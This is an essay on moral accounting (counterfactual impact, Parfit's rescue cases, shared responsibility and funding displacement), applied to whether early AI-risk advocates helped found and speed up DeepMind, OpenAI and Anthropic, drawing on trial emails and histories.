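# Credit and Blame for Jointly Caused AI Outcomes: Counterfactual Impact, Shapley Values and Causal Responsibility Applied to Early AI Risk Advocacy

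## Early AI risk advocates and the founding of the AI labs

From about 2000 a small circle of writers, researchers and donors argued that advanced artificial intelligence could be catastrophic for humanity. The best known was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Academics such as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the argument, and organisations, online forums and funders formed around it. "The movement" means the people and organisations that made this case before about 2016, along with those they recruited or funded.

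People credit the movement with helping to start the field of AI safety research, but also with helping to start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, companies that have since competed to build the systems it warned about. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the second point in a post of 3 February 2023, which Smoking Robot (2023) reprinted. In his opinion Yudkowsky, the most prominent person to warn of the danger, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or surpasses people across most kinds of thinking.) Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get its funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This was partly a jab, since Yudkowsky had been accusing Altman and his peers of bringing on humanity's end. But Yudkowsky has himself written that the launch of OpenAI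 wrecked humanity's chances of survival, so if both men are right, he helped to bring the danger closer.

Two quantities therefore matter. *Acceleration* is the number of years by which frontier AI arrives earlier than it otherwise would have. *Safety gains* are the added people, ideas, institutions and public attention devoted to preventing an AI catastrophe. The movement produced neither on its own. Chip makers, university laboratories, Google's shareholders and many people who had never heard of Yudkowsky also contributed. Any verdict on the movement's record therefore depends on how one divides credit and blame among them, which in turn depends on who did what.

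### DeepMind and the 2010 Singularity Summit

The earliest link between the advocates and the labs is Shane Legg, who popularised the term artificial general intelligence and founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of the company, *The Infinity Machine*, presents Legg as the person who introduced Hassabis to a circle that included Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey makes the stronger claim that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders.

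Legg's connection to the movement does not make DeepMind the movement's idea, because Hassabis developed his ambition to build AGI separately, through chess, a failed video game studio and a doctorate in neuroscience. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", in a passage quoted in a *Book review* on GreaterWrong.

Hassabis and Legg lacked money, and the movement ran a conference that attracted rich people interested in AGI, the Singularity Institute's annual Singularity Summit. Forbes (2009) reported that more than 800 people paid up to $498 to attend the 2009 Summit, held in New York the year before DeepMind was founded. The speakers included Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who co-founded PayPal. Thiel had by then given the institute more than $100,000. Hassabis and Legg went to the 2010 Summit looking for a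 first investor, and Thiel became that investor.

Accounts differ on how Hassabis and Legg reached Thiel. In Millicosm's retelling of Mallaby, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky then introduced them both to Thiel. Hagey writes that Yudkowsky helped make the connection. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* is vaguer, giving Yudkowsky "a role" in the introduction. A profile on LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, describes Hassabis meeting Thiel at Yudkowsky's conference but doesn't mention an introduction. In another account, Hassabis took the lead, having spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Summit because it was a way to reach Thiel.

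These versions can all be true. Hassabis may have planned for a year to meet Thiel and still needed somebody to introduce him. The differences matter because they affect who made the decisive contribution. If the introduction was decisive, Yudkowsky personally made a difference with a few minutes' effort. If the venue was decisive, the credit or blame shifts to the institute that ran the Summit and to Thiel, who helped pay for it. And if Hassabis did spend a year planning to reach one investor, he would probably have found another route to funding, though perhaps later and on worse terms.

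More than one person was behind the investment in DeepMind. Shortform (2026), summarising an interview with Mallaby, reports that Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm Founders Fund, championed DeepMind when most people thought AI was a dead end. Thiel contributed by leaving his partners free to make such bets. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who later became one of the largest donors to AI safety work, has said that his fund joined only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, correcting the common account that he co-funded DeepMind from the start.

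By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind. According to the GreaterWrong *Book review*, he found the company too expensive and, oddly for 2012, too mainstream. AlexNet, an image-recognition program from Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto, came out that year and persuaded the technology industry to take neural networks seriously. Elon Musk, who held a small stake in DeepMind, boasted about it to Google's co-founder Larry Page, and Google bought the company in 2014. Facebook had offered more, but Hassabis turned it down because he thought Mark Zuckerberg did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

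The movement's contribution to DeepMind was concentrated at the very beginning, when it supplied one co-founder's intellectual circle, a meeting place, probably an introduction, and an investor it had cultivated. Four years later, two of the largest companies in the world were bidding for the company.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the distrust of DeepMind

As part of the sale, Hassabis bargained for an oversight committee to ensure that Google used DeepMind's AI ethically and safely, and he invited Musk to join it. One meeting took place at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, with the investor Reid Hoffman also present. Musk then co-founded a rival lab, and the committee did not last. According to Mallaby, as quoted in the GreaterWrong review, Hassabis felt that Musk and Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans and used what they heard "to double-cross him".

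The reasons Musk, Altman and their colleagues started OpenAI are unusually well documented because Musk sued the company in 2024 and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. The jury rejected Musk's claims only because he had sued too late (Fortune, 2026), so no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose. The trial exhibits are still the best evidence of what that purpose was.

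The compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* opens with a message that Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, sent to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had considered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and concluded "almost definitely not". Since it would happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory that would build the first general AI, spread its power among individuals, and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

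The talk of safety came with proposals for formal controls. In October 2015 Altman suggested a Safety Board that would hold a "second key" for the release of anything dangerous, according to the trial exhibits listed in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field, 2026). Emails published by OpenAI (2024) show that in November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the laboratory released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

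The same correspondence also shows Musk's rivalry with DeepMind. His first idea for OpenAI's name was Freemind, which he explained as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In February 2016 he told his colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought the chance of it creating a true general intelligence within two or three years was likely above 10%. That April he answered a question from *The New York Times* by saying that AI's power needed to be widely distributed, beyond the control of any one company or person, and "That is why we created OpenAI."

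Musk's vocabulary in the November 2015 exchange goes back to the movement. He called AI potentially the biggest near-term existential threat and said that "action should follow belief", which is close to what the movement had been asking people to do. Yet none of the 2015 emails in the archive mentions Yudkowsky, whom Altman described eight years later as critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Hagey's account partly connects the two. It says that Thiel came to AI through Yudkowsky, and that Thiel's conversations with Altman about DeepMind's progress contributed to OpenAI's conception. On that account, Yudkowsky influenced the founding indirectly, through Thiel.

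Other explanations give the movement less credit or blame. On the first day of testimony, Musk said the whole story began when Larry Page called him a speciesist, someone who unfairly favours his own species, for worrying about AI replacing people (Fortune, 2026). He also told the court that Google had the money, the computers and the talent, with no counterbalance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman that could reshape AI's future* (2026). In The Verge's trial report, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, remembered a dinner at which Musk's first question was whether Hassabis was evil. Another explanation is injured pride, since Musk had tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014 and Mallaby describes him as still bitter about it a year later.

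Testimony from 2026 deserves less weight than emails from 2015. Musk's case depended on OpenAI having had a charitable mission to betray, and OpenAI published its selection of emails to discredit him. But the two sides agree on the founding purpose. Musk and Altman have both said publicly that they created OpenAI to develop advanced AI safely, according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. The 2015 messages support this, though they also show that safety was a recruiting tool. While drafting the opening of the launch announcement, Musk wrote that its "whole point" was to attract top talent.

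Not everyone who worried about AI risk approved of OpenAI. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, a correspondent whose name the court redacted wrote to Musk that OpenAI's plan to publish its work openly was "actually very dangerous", and pointed him to an essay on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular within the movement. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered that the company could become less open as AGI came nearer and that sharing everything helped with recruitment in the meantime. Concern about AI risk was thus both a motive for founding the laboratory and the basis of an early objection to it.

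Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributes the founding of both OpenAI and Anthropic to mistrust, in remarks reported by Windows Central. In his account, Hassabis of DeepMind planned to reach AGI first and use the lead to make it safe. Musk, Altman and Sutskever feared that he would become a dictator, so they built OpenAI, and some of their own people later split off to form Anthropic. Those people, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, left in 2020 and 2021, and Tallinn led the new company's first funding round. Of the three laboratories, Anthropic has the most direct ties to the movement.

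Kokotajlo's version leaves out money and ambition, but it brings out how each new laboratory changed the others' behaviour. According to the GreaterWrong review, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT in 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Mallaby judges that once consumers had taken to ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". The existence of Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety, may therefore have hastened the release that set off the commercial race.

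### The safety gains

Against this, defenders of the movement set several things that they think would otherwise have come later or not at all.

The early advocates' most basic contribution was to state the problem. Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the development of superintelligence. Hagey describes how Yudkowsky's institute turned from that goal to "friendly AI", the question of how to build a system more capable than people that still acts in their interest. Few respectable scientists wanted to discuss such machines. Altman recalled, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), that people were afraid even to talk to him in 2014 because he wanted to start an AGI effort. By then the movement had been publishing on the subject for over a decade.

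A research field followed the early advocacy, with its own grants, workshops and careers. Many of its members came through the rationalist community (readers and writers of Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning) or through effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The Spectator calls Yudkowsky a key thinker behind both. The leading laboratories then hired people from this field into their own safety teams, which is the gain closest to the development of AI systems.

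Public attention is harder to measure, but the 2026 trial gives some idea. Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all", and before testimony began the judge had to caution lawyers against broad arguments over whether AI is harmful. It is hard to imagine a judge needing to do that twenty years earlier in a dispute over a nonprofit's charter.

Some supporters also claim that the right people ended up in front. They argue that AGI was coming regardless, and that it is better for it to come from companies whose founders at least took the danger seriously than from a hedge fund or an ordinary corporate research division. This claim is weaker than the others. DeepMind's oversight committee failed, Google absorbed the company, and OpenAI's good founding intentions did not prevent the haste over ChatGPT. The claim also depends entirely on the assumption that somebody else would have done the same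 thing at about the same time.

The gains from the movement are also hard to count separately from the harms, since some gains depend on the laboratories existing. OpenAI's safety researchers could not have worked there if nobody had founded it, and Anthropic counts as both a gain and a harm. A counterfactual history without the movement therefore loses some of the gains along with the harms, because removing the laboratories also removes their safety teams.

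### The terms of the dispute

An *outcome* is the result for which people assign credit or blame, and it must be described exactly. If a friend's phone call delays your dinner from eight to nine, the call caused the delay but not the dinner. Similarly, the AI risk movement clearly did not cause AI. The serious claim is that it affected the timing of AI, or which companies lead and how hard they race.

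The *actor* is whoever receives the credit or blame. When a school choir wins a competition, one can praise the soloist, the whole choir, or the school that paid for the singing teacher. Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute and the movement are three different actors here. Thiel is a hard case because he funded the institute, but it is unclear whether he belonged to the movement or was only an influential contact.

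The *baseline* is the imagined world with which one compares the actual one. A neighbour who drives you to the airport saves you a lot of trouble if you would otherwise have walked, but very little if a bus was about to leave. In his first email to Musk, Altman used a baseline in which AI was going to happen anyway. On that assumption, starting another laboratory does the world almost no harm and might lead to a better winner. Without it, Altman was proposing to speed up something he had just wondered about stopping.

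Contributions are *jointly necessary* when none of them would have produced the result without the others. Many bank deposit boxes, for example, open only with both the customer's key and the bank's. DeepMind's first funding round may have been like this, if it required all of Hassabis's ambition, Legg's contacts, a conference and an investor with unusual tastes. Each person involved could then correctly say that the round would not have happened without them. But if each is credited with the whole round, the credit adds up to several times the actual result.

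A result is *overdetermined* when it would still have occurred if any one contributor had been absent. For example, two neighbours see smoke and both ring the fire brigade, when either call would have been enough to bring an engine. Neither call was necessary, but it would be strange to say that the calls had nothing to do with the engine's arrival. The rush of money into AI after 2012 looks more like this. Google, Facebook and others were all spending heavily, so it is hard to name one buyer or backer whose absence would have left the field short of money.

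A contribution is *replaceable* when somebody else would otherwise have made it. If a supply teacher turns down a day's work, the class usually still gets a teacher, because the agency rings the next name on its list. In the fire brigade case both calls happened, whereas the second teacher sets out only if the first refuses. This makes replaceability much harder to check, since the substitute never appears in the record if the first teacher accepts. Replacement can also be partial, as when the next teacher arrives an hour late or does not know the subject. The evidence on DeepMind's first investment is mixed. Altman's memory of 2014 suggests that few people would have funded an AGI company four years earlier, while Thiel's complaint of late 2012 suggests that he was needed only for a short time. The two recollections may not conflict, since investors could have warmed to neural networks well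 before talk of AGI became respectable. How many years the movement's early push gained depends on the gap between those two changes, and so do judgements of later acts such as a safety-minded foundation's 2017 grant to OpenAI.

People who argue about the movement often use these words while switching between three questions. The first is what difference the movement made, which means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. The second is what share of a joint result it should receive, where the shares of everyone involved have to add up to the whole. The third is whether it is to blame, which depends partly on what its members knew, what they could have foreseen and what else they might have done.

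Yudkowsky's counterfactual impact, share of responsibility and blame can easily differ. If DeepMind would have found no money in 2010 without his introduction, he made a large difference, perhaps as large as anyone's. His share might still be small, since Hassabis, Legg, Nosek and Thiel were each as indispensable as he was, and the later choices of Google, Musk and Altman did more to turn one company into a race. His blame depends on what someone in his position should have expected from introducing two researchers, one of whom already shared his worries, to a donor who already supported his institute.

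The question of foresight is more pressing for OpenAI's founders, because they had the warning in writing. Besides the anonymous letter of January 2016, there is Musk's email that April to Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, asking for an early unit of a new supercomputer. Musk described OpenAI as a nonprofit whose goal was safe AGI and said he hoped he was not "paving the road to hell with good intentions". Huang said he would make sure OpenAI got one of the first.

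## Counterfactual impact: the difference the movement made

On the counterfactual view, the impact of Yudkowsky's introduction to Thiel depends only on how DeepMind would have fared without it, not on how many other people helped.

The measure is a subtraction. For any actor A:

*impact of A = value of the world as it went − value of the world as it would have gone without A*

A negative result means that the world would have gone better without A, so acceleration and safety gains can both go into the same sum. In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, David Manheim (2023) thinks the counterfactual view needs correcting, but he opens with a well-known statement of it by William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism: "What matters is not who does good but whether good is done". A donor or conference organiser who wants to do as much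 good as she can needs to weigh only the part of the future that depends on her choice, because she can't change what was going to happen anyway.

"Without A" can mean that the actor never existed, or that it existed but did one thing differently. Removing the Singularity Institute from history removes its essays, conferences and introductions, while cancelling the 2010 Summit removes a single event. Someone could consistently think that the institute was beneficial and that the Summit was a mistake. Changing a single act is the better comparison for drawing lessons about conduct, because the institute's staff in 2010 could decide whether to hold a Summit but not whether the institute had ever existed.

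A counterfactual has to include how other people would have responded to the change. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against the common mistake of removing one actor and assuming everyone else would have acted as they did. Without the introduction, Hassabis might have approached Thiel at the Summit himself rather than giving up and going home.

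Impact also depends on when one measures it. *Realised impact* is the difference between how things turned out and how they would have turned out otherwise. *Expected impact* is the average of the differences a choice might make, weighted by their probability at the time of the choice. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) illustrates this with a voter in a large marginal state, who has perhaps one chance in 100 million of deciding a presidential election. That voter's realised impact is almost certainly zero. But 200 million Americans (Parfit's figure) will live under the winner, so the expected benefit of the vote is twice what the better candidate would bring the average American. Voting is worthwhile if that average gain is more than half the burden of voting. Similarly, an advocate whose talk in 2005 changed nobody's mind may still have been right to give it.

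### Parfit's rescue missions

Parfit gives the main argument for the formula in the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics". The first mistake is the *share-of-the-total view*, that each member of a group produces only a share of the good the group does. On this view, if five people together save a hundred lives, each has saved twenty. Parfit uses two cases to show that following this view leads to bad choices, though many people find it natural.

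In the First Rescue Mission, flood water is rising around a hundred miners in a shaft. A lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform, and five people, including you, are available. If you go elsewhere, the other four will save the miners, and you can save ten other people by yourself. On the share-of-the-total view, you should join the four, because your share would be a fifth of a hundred lives, or twenty, which is more than ten. But the ten other people would then die needlessly, because 110 people would survive if you went elsewhere, instead of 100.

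One can try to repair the view by subtracting from your share whatever your joining takes from the others' shares. Without you, the other four would have saved twenty-five lives each, and with you they save twenty each. Your joining reduces their combined share by twenty, which cancels your own share of twenty. The repaired view correctly implies that you should save the ten.

But the repaired view fails in the Second Rescue Mission. You are one of only four people who can reach the platform, and all hundred people there die if any of the four stays away. You could instead save fifty others elsewhere. Your share of the joint rescue is twenty-five, and joining doesn't reduce anyone else's share, so the view implies that you should save the fifty and let the hundred die. To give the right answer, the view must also count what your joining adds to the others' shares. Each of the other three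 goes from saving nobody to saving twenty-five, which adds seventy-five to your own twenty-five, for a total of a hundred.

Parfit's view now no longer divides the benefit into shares. Each of the four rescuers counts as saving all hundred people, which is also the result of the counterfactual formula. Parfit concludes that the act that benefits people most is the one whose consequence is that people benefit most, even if many other people's acts are also among the causes. He accepts that this departs from ordinary speech. If you save someone's life when a bystander would certainly have saved it anyway, we would normally say you had greatly benefited that person. Parfit says you have not benefited them at all, and that you should have saved somebody else's arm instead.

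By this argument, if the introduction to Thiel was necessary for DeepMind to exist, Yudkowsky's impact includes everything that followed from the company's existence, however many other people were also necessary. A common defence of the movement is that the advocates' part was small because Google, Thiel and hundreds of engineers also built DeepMind. That defence works only if somebody else would have produced a similar result without the introduction.

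The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) treats the question as settled. It takes issue with the philosopher Leif Wenar, who asked whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a Malawian boy, given that other people invented the bed nets and the boy's mother chose to use one. The post compares two ways of spending $100 on life-saving medicine, paying a person to deliver it or paying a robot. If people share credit with other people but not with machines, paying the robot does twice as much good, which is absurd.

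One of the post's readers commented, rightly it seems, that Wenar was talking about how to divide credit, while Parfit was talking about how to decide what to do. Parfit's arguments all start from someone who still has a choice to make. They are very strong on how an advocate in 2010 should have reasoned about holding a conference, but less helpful on how a historian should describe what a dozen people brought about together. Toby Ord has since used the rescue cases to argue against the Shapley value, the main formal method for dividing up joint results, and his argument also concerns choices.

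### Harm that people do together

Parfit did not think the formula was enough by itself. In his simplest counterexample, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. If X had not fired, the man would still have died, and the same is true of Y. Each therefore has a counterfactual impact of zero, and judging acts only by their separate effects would imply that neither X nor Y acted wrongly.

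Parfit's amendment is that an act can be wrong, even if it harms nobody, because it is "one of a set of acts that together harm other people". X and Y together killed the man, since he would have lived if neither had fired. To avoid including everyone, Parfit restricts the set to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire is excluded because X and Y could have prevented the death without him.

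The amendment depends on what each person would have done if the others had behaved. In one version, X tricks the victim into drinking a fatal, painful poison, and Y then kills him painlessly before it takes effect. X and Y together harm him. In another version, Y kills the dying man only because it is the only way to save someone else's life. If X had not poisoned him, Y would have left him alone, so X alone is the smallest group that harms him, and Y has done nothing wrong.

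Altman's case to Musk for getting to AGI before Google resembles the reasoning of the blameless Y. By Parfit's standard, that reasoning excuses OpenAI's founders only if they acted solely because of what Google was doing and the new laboratory did not make matters worse. If they wanted to build AGI regardless, they belong in the same group as Google. The emails support the first condition fairly well, because they discuss DeepMind constantly, but Altman's memory of wanting to start an AGI effort in 2014 is evidence against it.

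Sometimes Parfit's test also fails to pick out a single smallest group. In the Third Rescue Mission, five people stand on the platform when four would do. Any two of them could have doomed the miners by stepping off together, so there are ten equally small groups and no reason to prefer one. Parfit's answer is that someone has no moral reason to join a group if she believes that it is too large, or would be if she joined. A group is too large if one or more of its members could have dropped out without reducing the benefit.

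Philosophers still disagree about what the amendment implies. According to Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, Frank Jackson thought the supposed mistake was no mistake, while Ben Eggleston accepted the amendment but thought it clashed with Parfit's attack on shares, because it seems to make mere membership of a group matter. Petersson's solution is to separate *marginal contribution*, making a difference to whether something happens, from *causal responsibility*, being part of how it came about. Y's bullet makes no marginal difference but is still part of what killed the man. On this view, a person who merely agreed with the early advocates shares no guilt for the laboratories, but one who introduced founders to investors might, even if the founders and investors would have met anyway.

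Someone who makes this concession can still use the subtraction to measure impact, but can no longer conclude from an impact of zero that nobody did anything wrong.

### Totals that come out too large or too small

A frequent complaint about the counterfactual measure is that it counts the same good several times. *Triple counting impact in EA* (Joey 2018) opens with the World Health Organization in the 1990s, where separate groups used different methods to estimate deaths from each disease and ended up counting some deaths two or three times. Charities can do something similar. In the essay's example, Victoria hears about effective giving through Giving What We Can, finds good animal charities through Animal Charity Evaluators, and gives $1 million. The donation would not have happened without Victoria and both organisations, so each of the three has a counterfactual impact of $1 million,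 and their impacts add up to $3 million.

The reply is that these numbers shouldn't be added up, because each one measures what would change if one party were missing and the other two responded. To find the impact of all three together, one has to imagine all three missing, which gives $1 million. Double counting was an error for the health organisation, which needed a total for each disease, but Victoria doesn't need a total to decide whether to donate.

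A sharper version of the objection is that reasoning this way can lead people to do less good together. *Shapley values* (Nuño Sempere, 2019) uses an example from Rohin Shah in which Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and do 10 units apiece. If both give to P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because P fails without either donation. If they fund Q and R, each has an impact of only 10. So each prefers P, and the world gets 15 units of good instead of 20.

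This goes wrong only if Alice forgets that Bob will respond to her. If he would follow her lead, giving to P leads to a world with 15 units and giving to Q leads to one with 20, so she should choose Q. If he has already sent his money to P and can't get it back, P gives 15 and Q gives 10, so she should choose P. Shah accepted this in a comment on *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, but doubted that organisations do the full calculation when they report their impact. Even careful calculation doesn't solve the problem if Alice and Bob can't talk and each expects the other to choose P. Both will then choose P, and each will be doing the best they can given the other's choice. Parfit saw this and added a rule that people should ask whether they belong to a group that could do better and, if they can, persuade it to do so.

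The sum of individual counterfactual impacts can also be too small. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at about the same time. If either man had not done so, the world would still have had calculus, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero and neither seems to have contributed anything. Sempere gives a harmful version, in which ten people each copy and release GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the first release does all the damage. Each person's counterfactual impact is again zero, because the other nine would have released the model anyway.

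Parfit's amendment gives the right answer for the ten copyists, since the smallest group that could have prevented the harm is all ten of them. If we remove both Newton and Leibniz, we find that together they made an enormous difference. If we remove only one, an answer near zero seems correct, provided the other really would have produced the same thing. It would rarely be exactly zero, though. If one of them had been, say, ten years ahead, he would have given the world ten more years of calculus. The movement's effect on AI is also a matter of timing. Even if AGI was coming anyway, the movement still had an impact of some number of years, though that number might be small.

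### Displacing other people's money

One funder's gift often changes what another funder does, so donors have had to think harder than most people about how others respond. When one gift draws in another, people call it *leverage*. In the forum essay's example, the Against Malaria Foundation buys $1 million worth of bed nets, which persuades the Gates Foundation to add $400,000. Sempere supposes that Gates would otherwise have spent its money on something half as good. The first gift has then achieved $1.2 million worth of bed nets, which is the original $1 million plus Gates's $400,000, minus the $200,000 worth of good that Gates's money would have done elsewhere.

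The opposite effect is *displacement*, or funging. Suppose the British aid department would have paid $500,000 for the nets if the foundation had stayed out, and instead spends the money on something half as good. The foundation's $1 million has then done only as much good as $750,000 spent on nets.

GiveWell, which evaluates charities, published a real calculation of this kind in *The fungibility question* (2024), for a programme of seasonal preventive treatment for malaria. It thought there was a 20% chance that one of the two big international malaria funders would pay for the programme in Sokoto State, Nigeria, if GiveWell did not, and a 65% chance in Togo. It also estimated that those funders' money, once freed, does about 14% as much good as the treatment. Each displaced dollar therefore loses 86% of its value, so a grant keeps about 83% of its apparent impact in Sokoto and about 44%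 in Togo. GiveWell finally estimated that the programme is 30 times as cost-effective as handing out cash in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo. By this arithmetic, displacement explains a good part of the gap.

A reader asked GiveWell why it had settled on 20% rather than 5% or 80%. Chandler Brotak of GiveWell conceded that the numbers are subjective guesses, but said the organisation had sometimes checked whether programmes it turned down found money elsewhere. Such checks are about the best evidence one can have on a counterfactual. For DeepMind, the equivalent would be a list of the other investors Hassabis and Legg approached in 2010 and what they said.

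GiveWell (2011) warned that the more leverage you claim, the more likely it is that someone else is leveraging you. If another funder puts in far more than you do, it may well have wanted the project anyway, and may be using your contribution to get a bigger budget. The same doubt applies to the movement's dealings with the laboratories. Musk and Altman used the promise of safety to attract researchers who might otherwise have stayed at Google, and on that account OpenAI leveraged the movement, though an advocate might say that a few essays and conferences drew a great deal of Musk's money towards safety.

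Manheim objects to thinking in terms of counterfactual impact at all, because he thinks it leads donors to hope that somebody else will pay and to treat people who share their goals as rivals for impact. Some donors do think this way, but the formula doesn't require it. Tricking another donor into a worse use of money lowers your own impact, because the calculation includes what that donor would otherwise have done with it.

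### Three vaccine teams

Manheim's main example is the race for a Covid vaccine. Around the end of 2020, Western regulators approved vaccines from AstraZeneca, Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna. If any one of them had failed, the other two would still have been available, so in hindsight each seems to have had very little impact. Yet it would be odd to conclude that the three teams had wasted their time.

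Part of the answer is that nobody knew beforehand which vaccines would work. Suppose that each of three teams has an independent 50% chance of success. A team makes the difference only if it succeeds and the other two fail, which has a chance of ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. The figures for the three teams add up to 37.5%. But the chance that at least one vaccine works is 87.5%, since all three fail only one time in eight. The 50-point gap is the chance that two or three teams succeed, in which case removing any one of them would still leave a working vaccine. As with Victoria's donation, the individual figures need not add up to the combined effect, because each is calculated by removing one team while the other two keep working.

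Manheim replies that this makes bad decisions likely. If a working vaccine is worth only three times what it costs to fund a team, each team will expect a return of three times 12.5%, or 37.5% of its cost. No team will then take part, so the world gets no vaccine.

The commenter tobycrisford replied that the 12.5% assumes the other two teams are certain to go ahead, and is the wrong number if they are still deciding too. If a team costs 1 and a working vaccine is worth 3, one team working alone has an expected profit of 0.5, two teams together have an expected profit of 0.25, and three have an expected loss of 0.375. So 12.5% is the right figure for a third team when the other two have committed, but the teams go wrong if all three assume they are the third. Manheim meant his example to show that the method leads to too little funding, but with these values, funding all three teams would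 also have been a mistake.

If the teams want the same thing, they can talk and agree that one of them will go ahead. Without talking, they do worse. Suppose each team doesn't know what the others are doing and goes ahead with the probability at which trying and not trying look equally good, about 37% here. Then there is a one in four chance that nobody tries, and the expected profit is about 0.27, roughly half of what they would have secured by talking.

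It therefore matters whether the other actors have made up their minds. Another actor's choice is a *live decision* if it is still open and may respond to yours. When the others' choices are settled, the counterfactual measure gives the right answer. When they are live, using the measure requires you to predict people who are trying to predict you. Manheim argues that effective altruist funders are now large enough to be in this situation normally. tobycrisford partly agrees, at least where there are too many actors to coordinate or their goals differ. The early movement was tiny by comparison, but the people it dealt with were making live decisions, among them a founder looking for his first investor.

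### Benefits that come in lumps

Even a donor with the right formula must estimate the numbers that go into it. Charity evaluators usually predict what the next dollar will do from what earlier dollars did. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) call this *myopic marginalism* and say it works only if benefits grow smoothly with the amount of money or effort.

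In one thought experiment, a farmer named Mnemosyne needs to clear a lump of hardened magma from her land. She can't move it alone, but she can with her wife Scathach. By counterfactual impact, the first worker achieves nothing and the second moves the lump, though neither worked better. If Mnemosyne has a field full of lumps and judges from the first worker's results, she will never hire anyone.

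Social change often works this way. As long as nearly every family in a community practises footbinding or female genital mutilation, a family that refuses harms its daughter's chances of marriage, so the first few refusals can leave people worse off. Once enough families refuse, the penalty disappears and the practice collapses. Footbinding lasted a thousand years in China but ended within a generation. Judged by its past results, a campaign against it would have looked useless until it succeeded.

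Côté and Steuwer argue that a test that can't detect one type of success gives no grounds for ranking it against another type. This is their reply to a possible defence of evaluators, that bed nets have proved their worth and campaigns have not. They also say that a donor can reasonably prefer well-understood benefits to uncertain ones, but that reason doesn't require everyone to share this preference.

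None of this counts against counterfactual impact itself. A campaigner who doesn't know how near the tipping point is can multiply the whole benefit by her chance of triggering it, as Parfit's voter does. But that chance is hard to estimate. Elections happen often and pollsters study them, while footbinding existed in only one country and ended once. Côté and Steuwer accept that some lumpy projects, such as a water treatment plant with a known building cost, are still easy to estimate. For the rest, they think people should admit that their rankings of charities are much vaguer than they look.

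Building a field of research is probably one of the vague cases. The leading laboratories began hiring safety staff only after the advocates had been publishing for more than a decade, so an evaluation of the institute's results per dollar in 2008 would have found almost none. The harm is uneven in the same way, because an introduction to an investor may have been worth far more to DeepMind in 2010 than in 2013, when AlexNet had already attracted many buyers.

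### Comparing whole histories

The counterfactual method is convenient for assessing a movement because it takes only one comparison, between what happened and what would have happened if Yudkowsky, Bostrom, the institute and its donors had all been absent. There is no need to divide the credit or blame among them and then add up their shares.

But that comparison is between two whole histories. Without the early advocates there may have been no Summit, and Thiel might then not have invested in DeepMind, or might have invested later. A later or weaker DeepMind would have changed what Google bought in 2014, and so what Musk feared in 2015. Each step requires a guess about what people would have done, and an error in an early step affects all the later ones.

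*Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (Hájek 2024) argues that there may be no fact about how much better or worse the world would have been if someone had acted differently, which is a worse problem than not knowing the answer. Suppose you helped an old lady across the road when you could have gone to the pub. If you had gone to the pub and someone had later tossed a coin, Hájek thinks it is not true that the coin would have landed heads and not true that it would have landed tails. Over a long enough period, such chance events, including which children people conceive, determine most of history. He adds that even in a world without chance, "if you had gone to the pub" doesn't specify when you would have arrived, and small differences in timing can have large effects.

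His argument applies to every action, yet people still sensibly prefer some actions to others. Hájek considers several repairs, including looking only at short-term and less specific consequences, or assigning probabilities to the possible outcomes. For the movement, assigning probabilities means replacing "AI would have arrived three years later" (an invented figure) with a set of possible delays, each with a probability. Any honest estimate of how much the movement sped up AI will therefore be a range.

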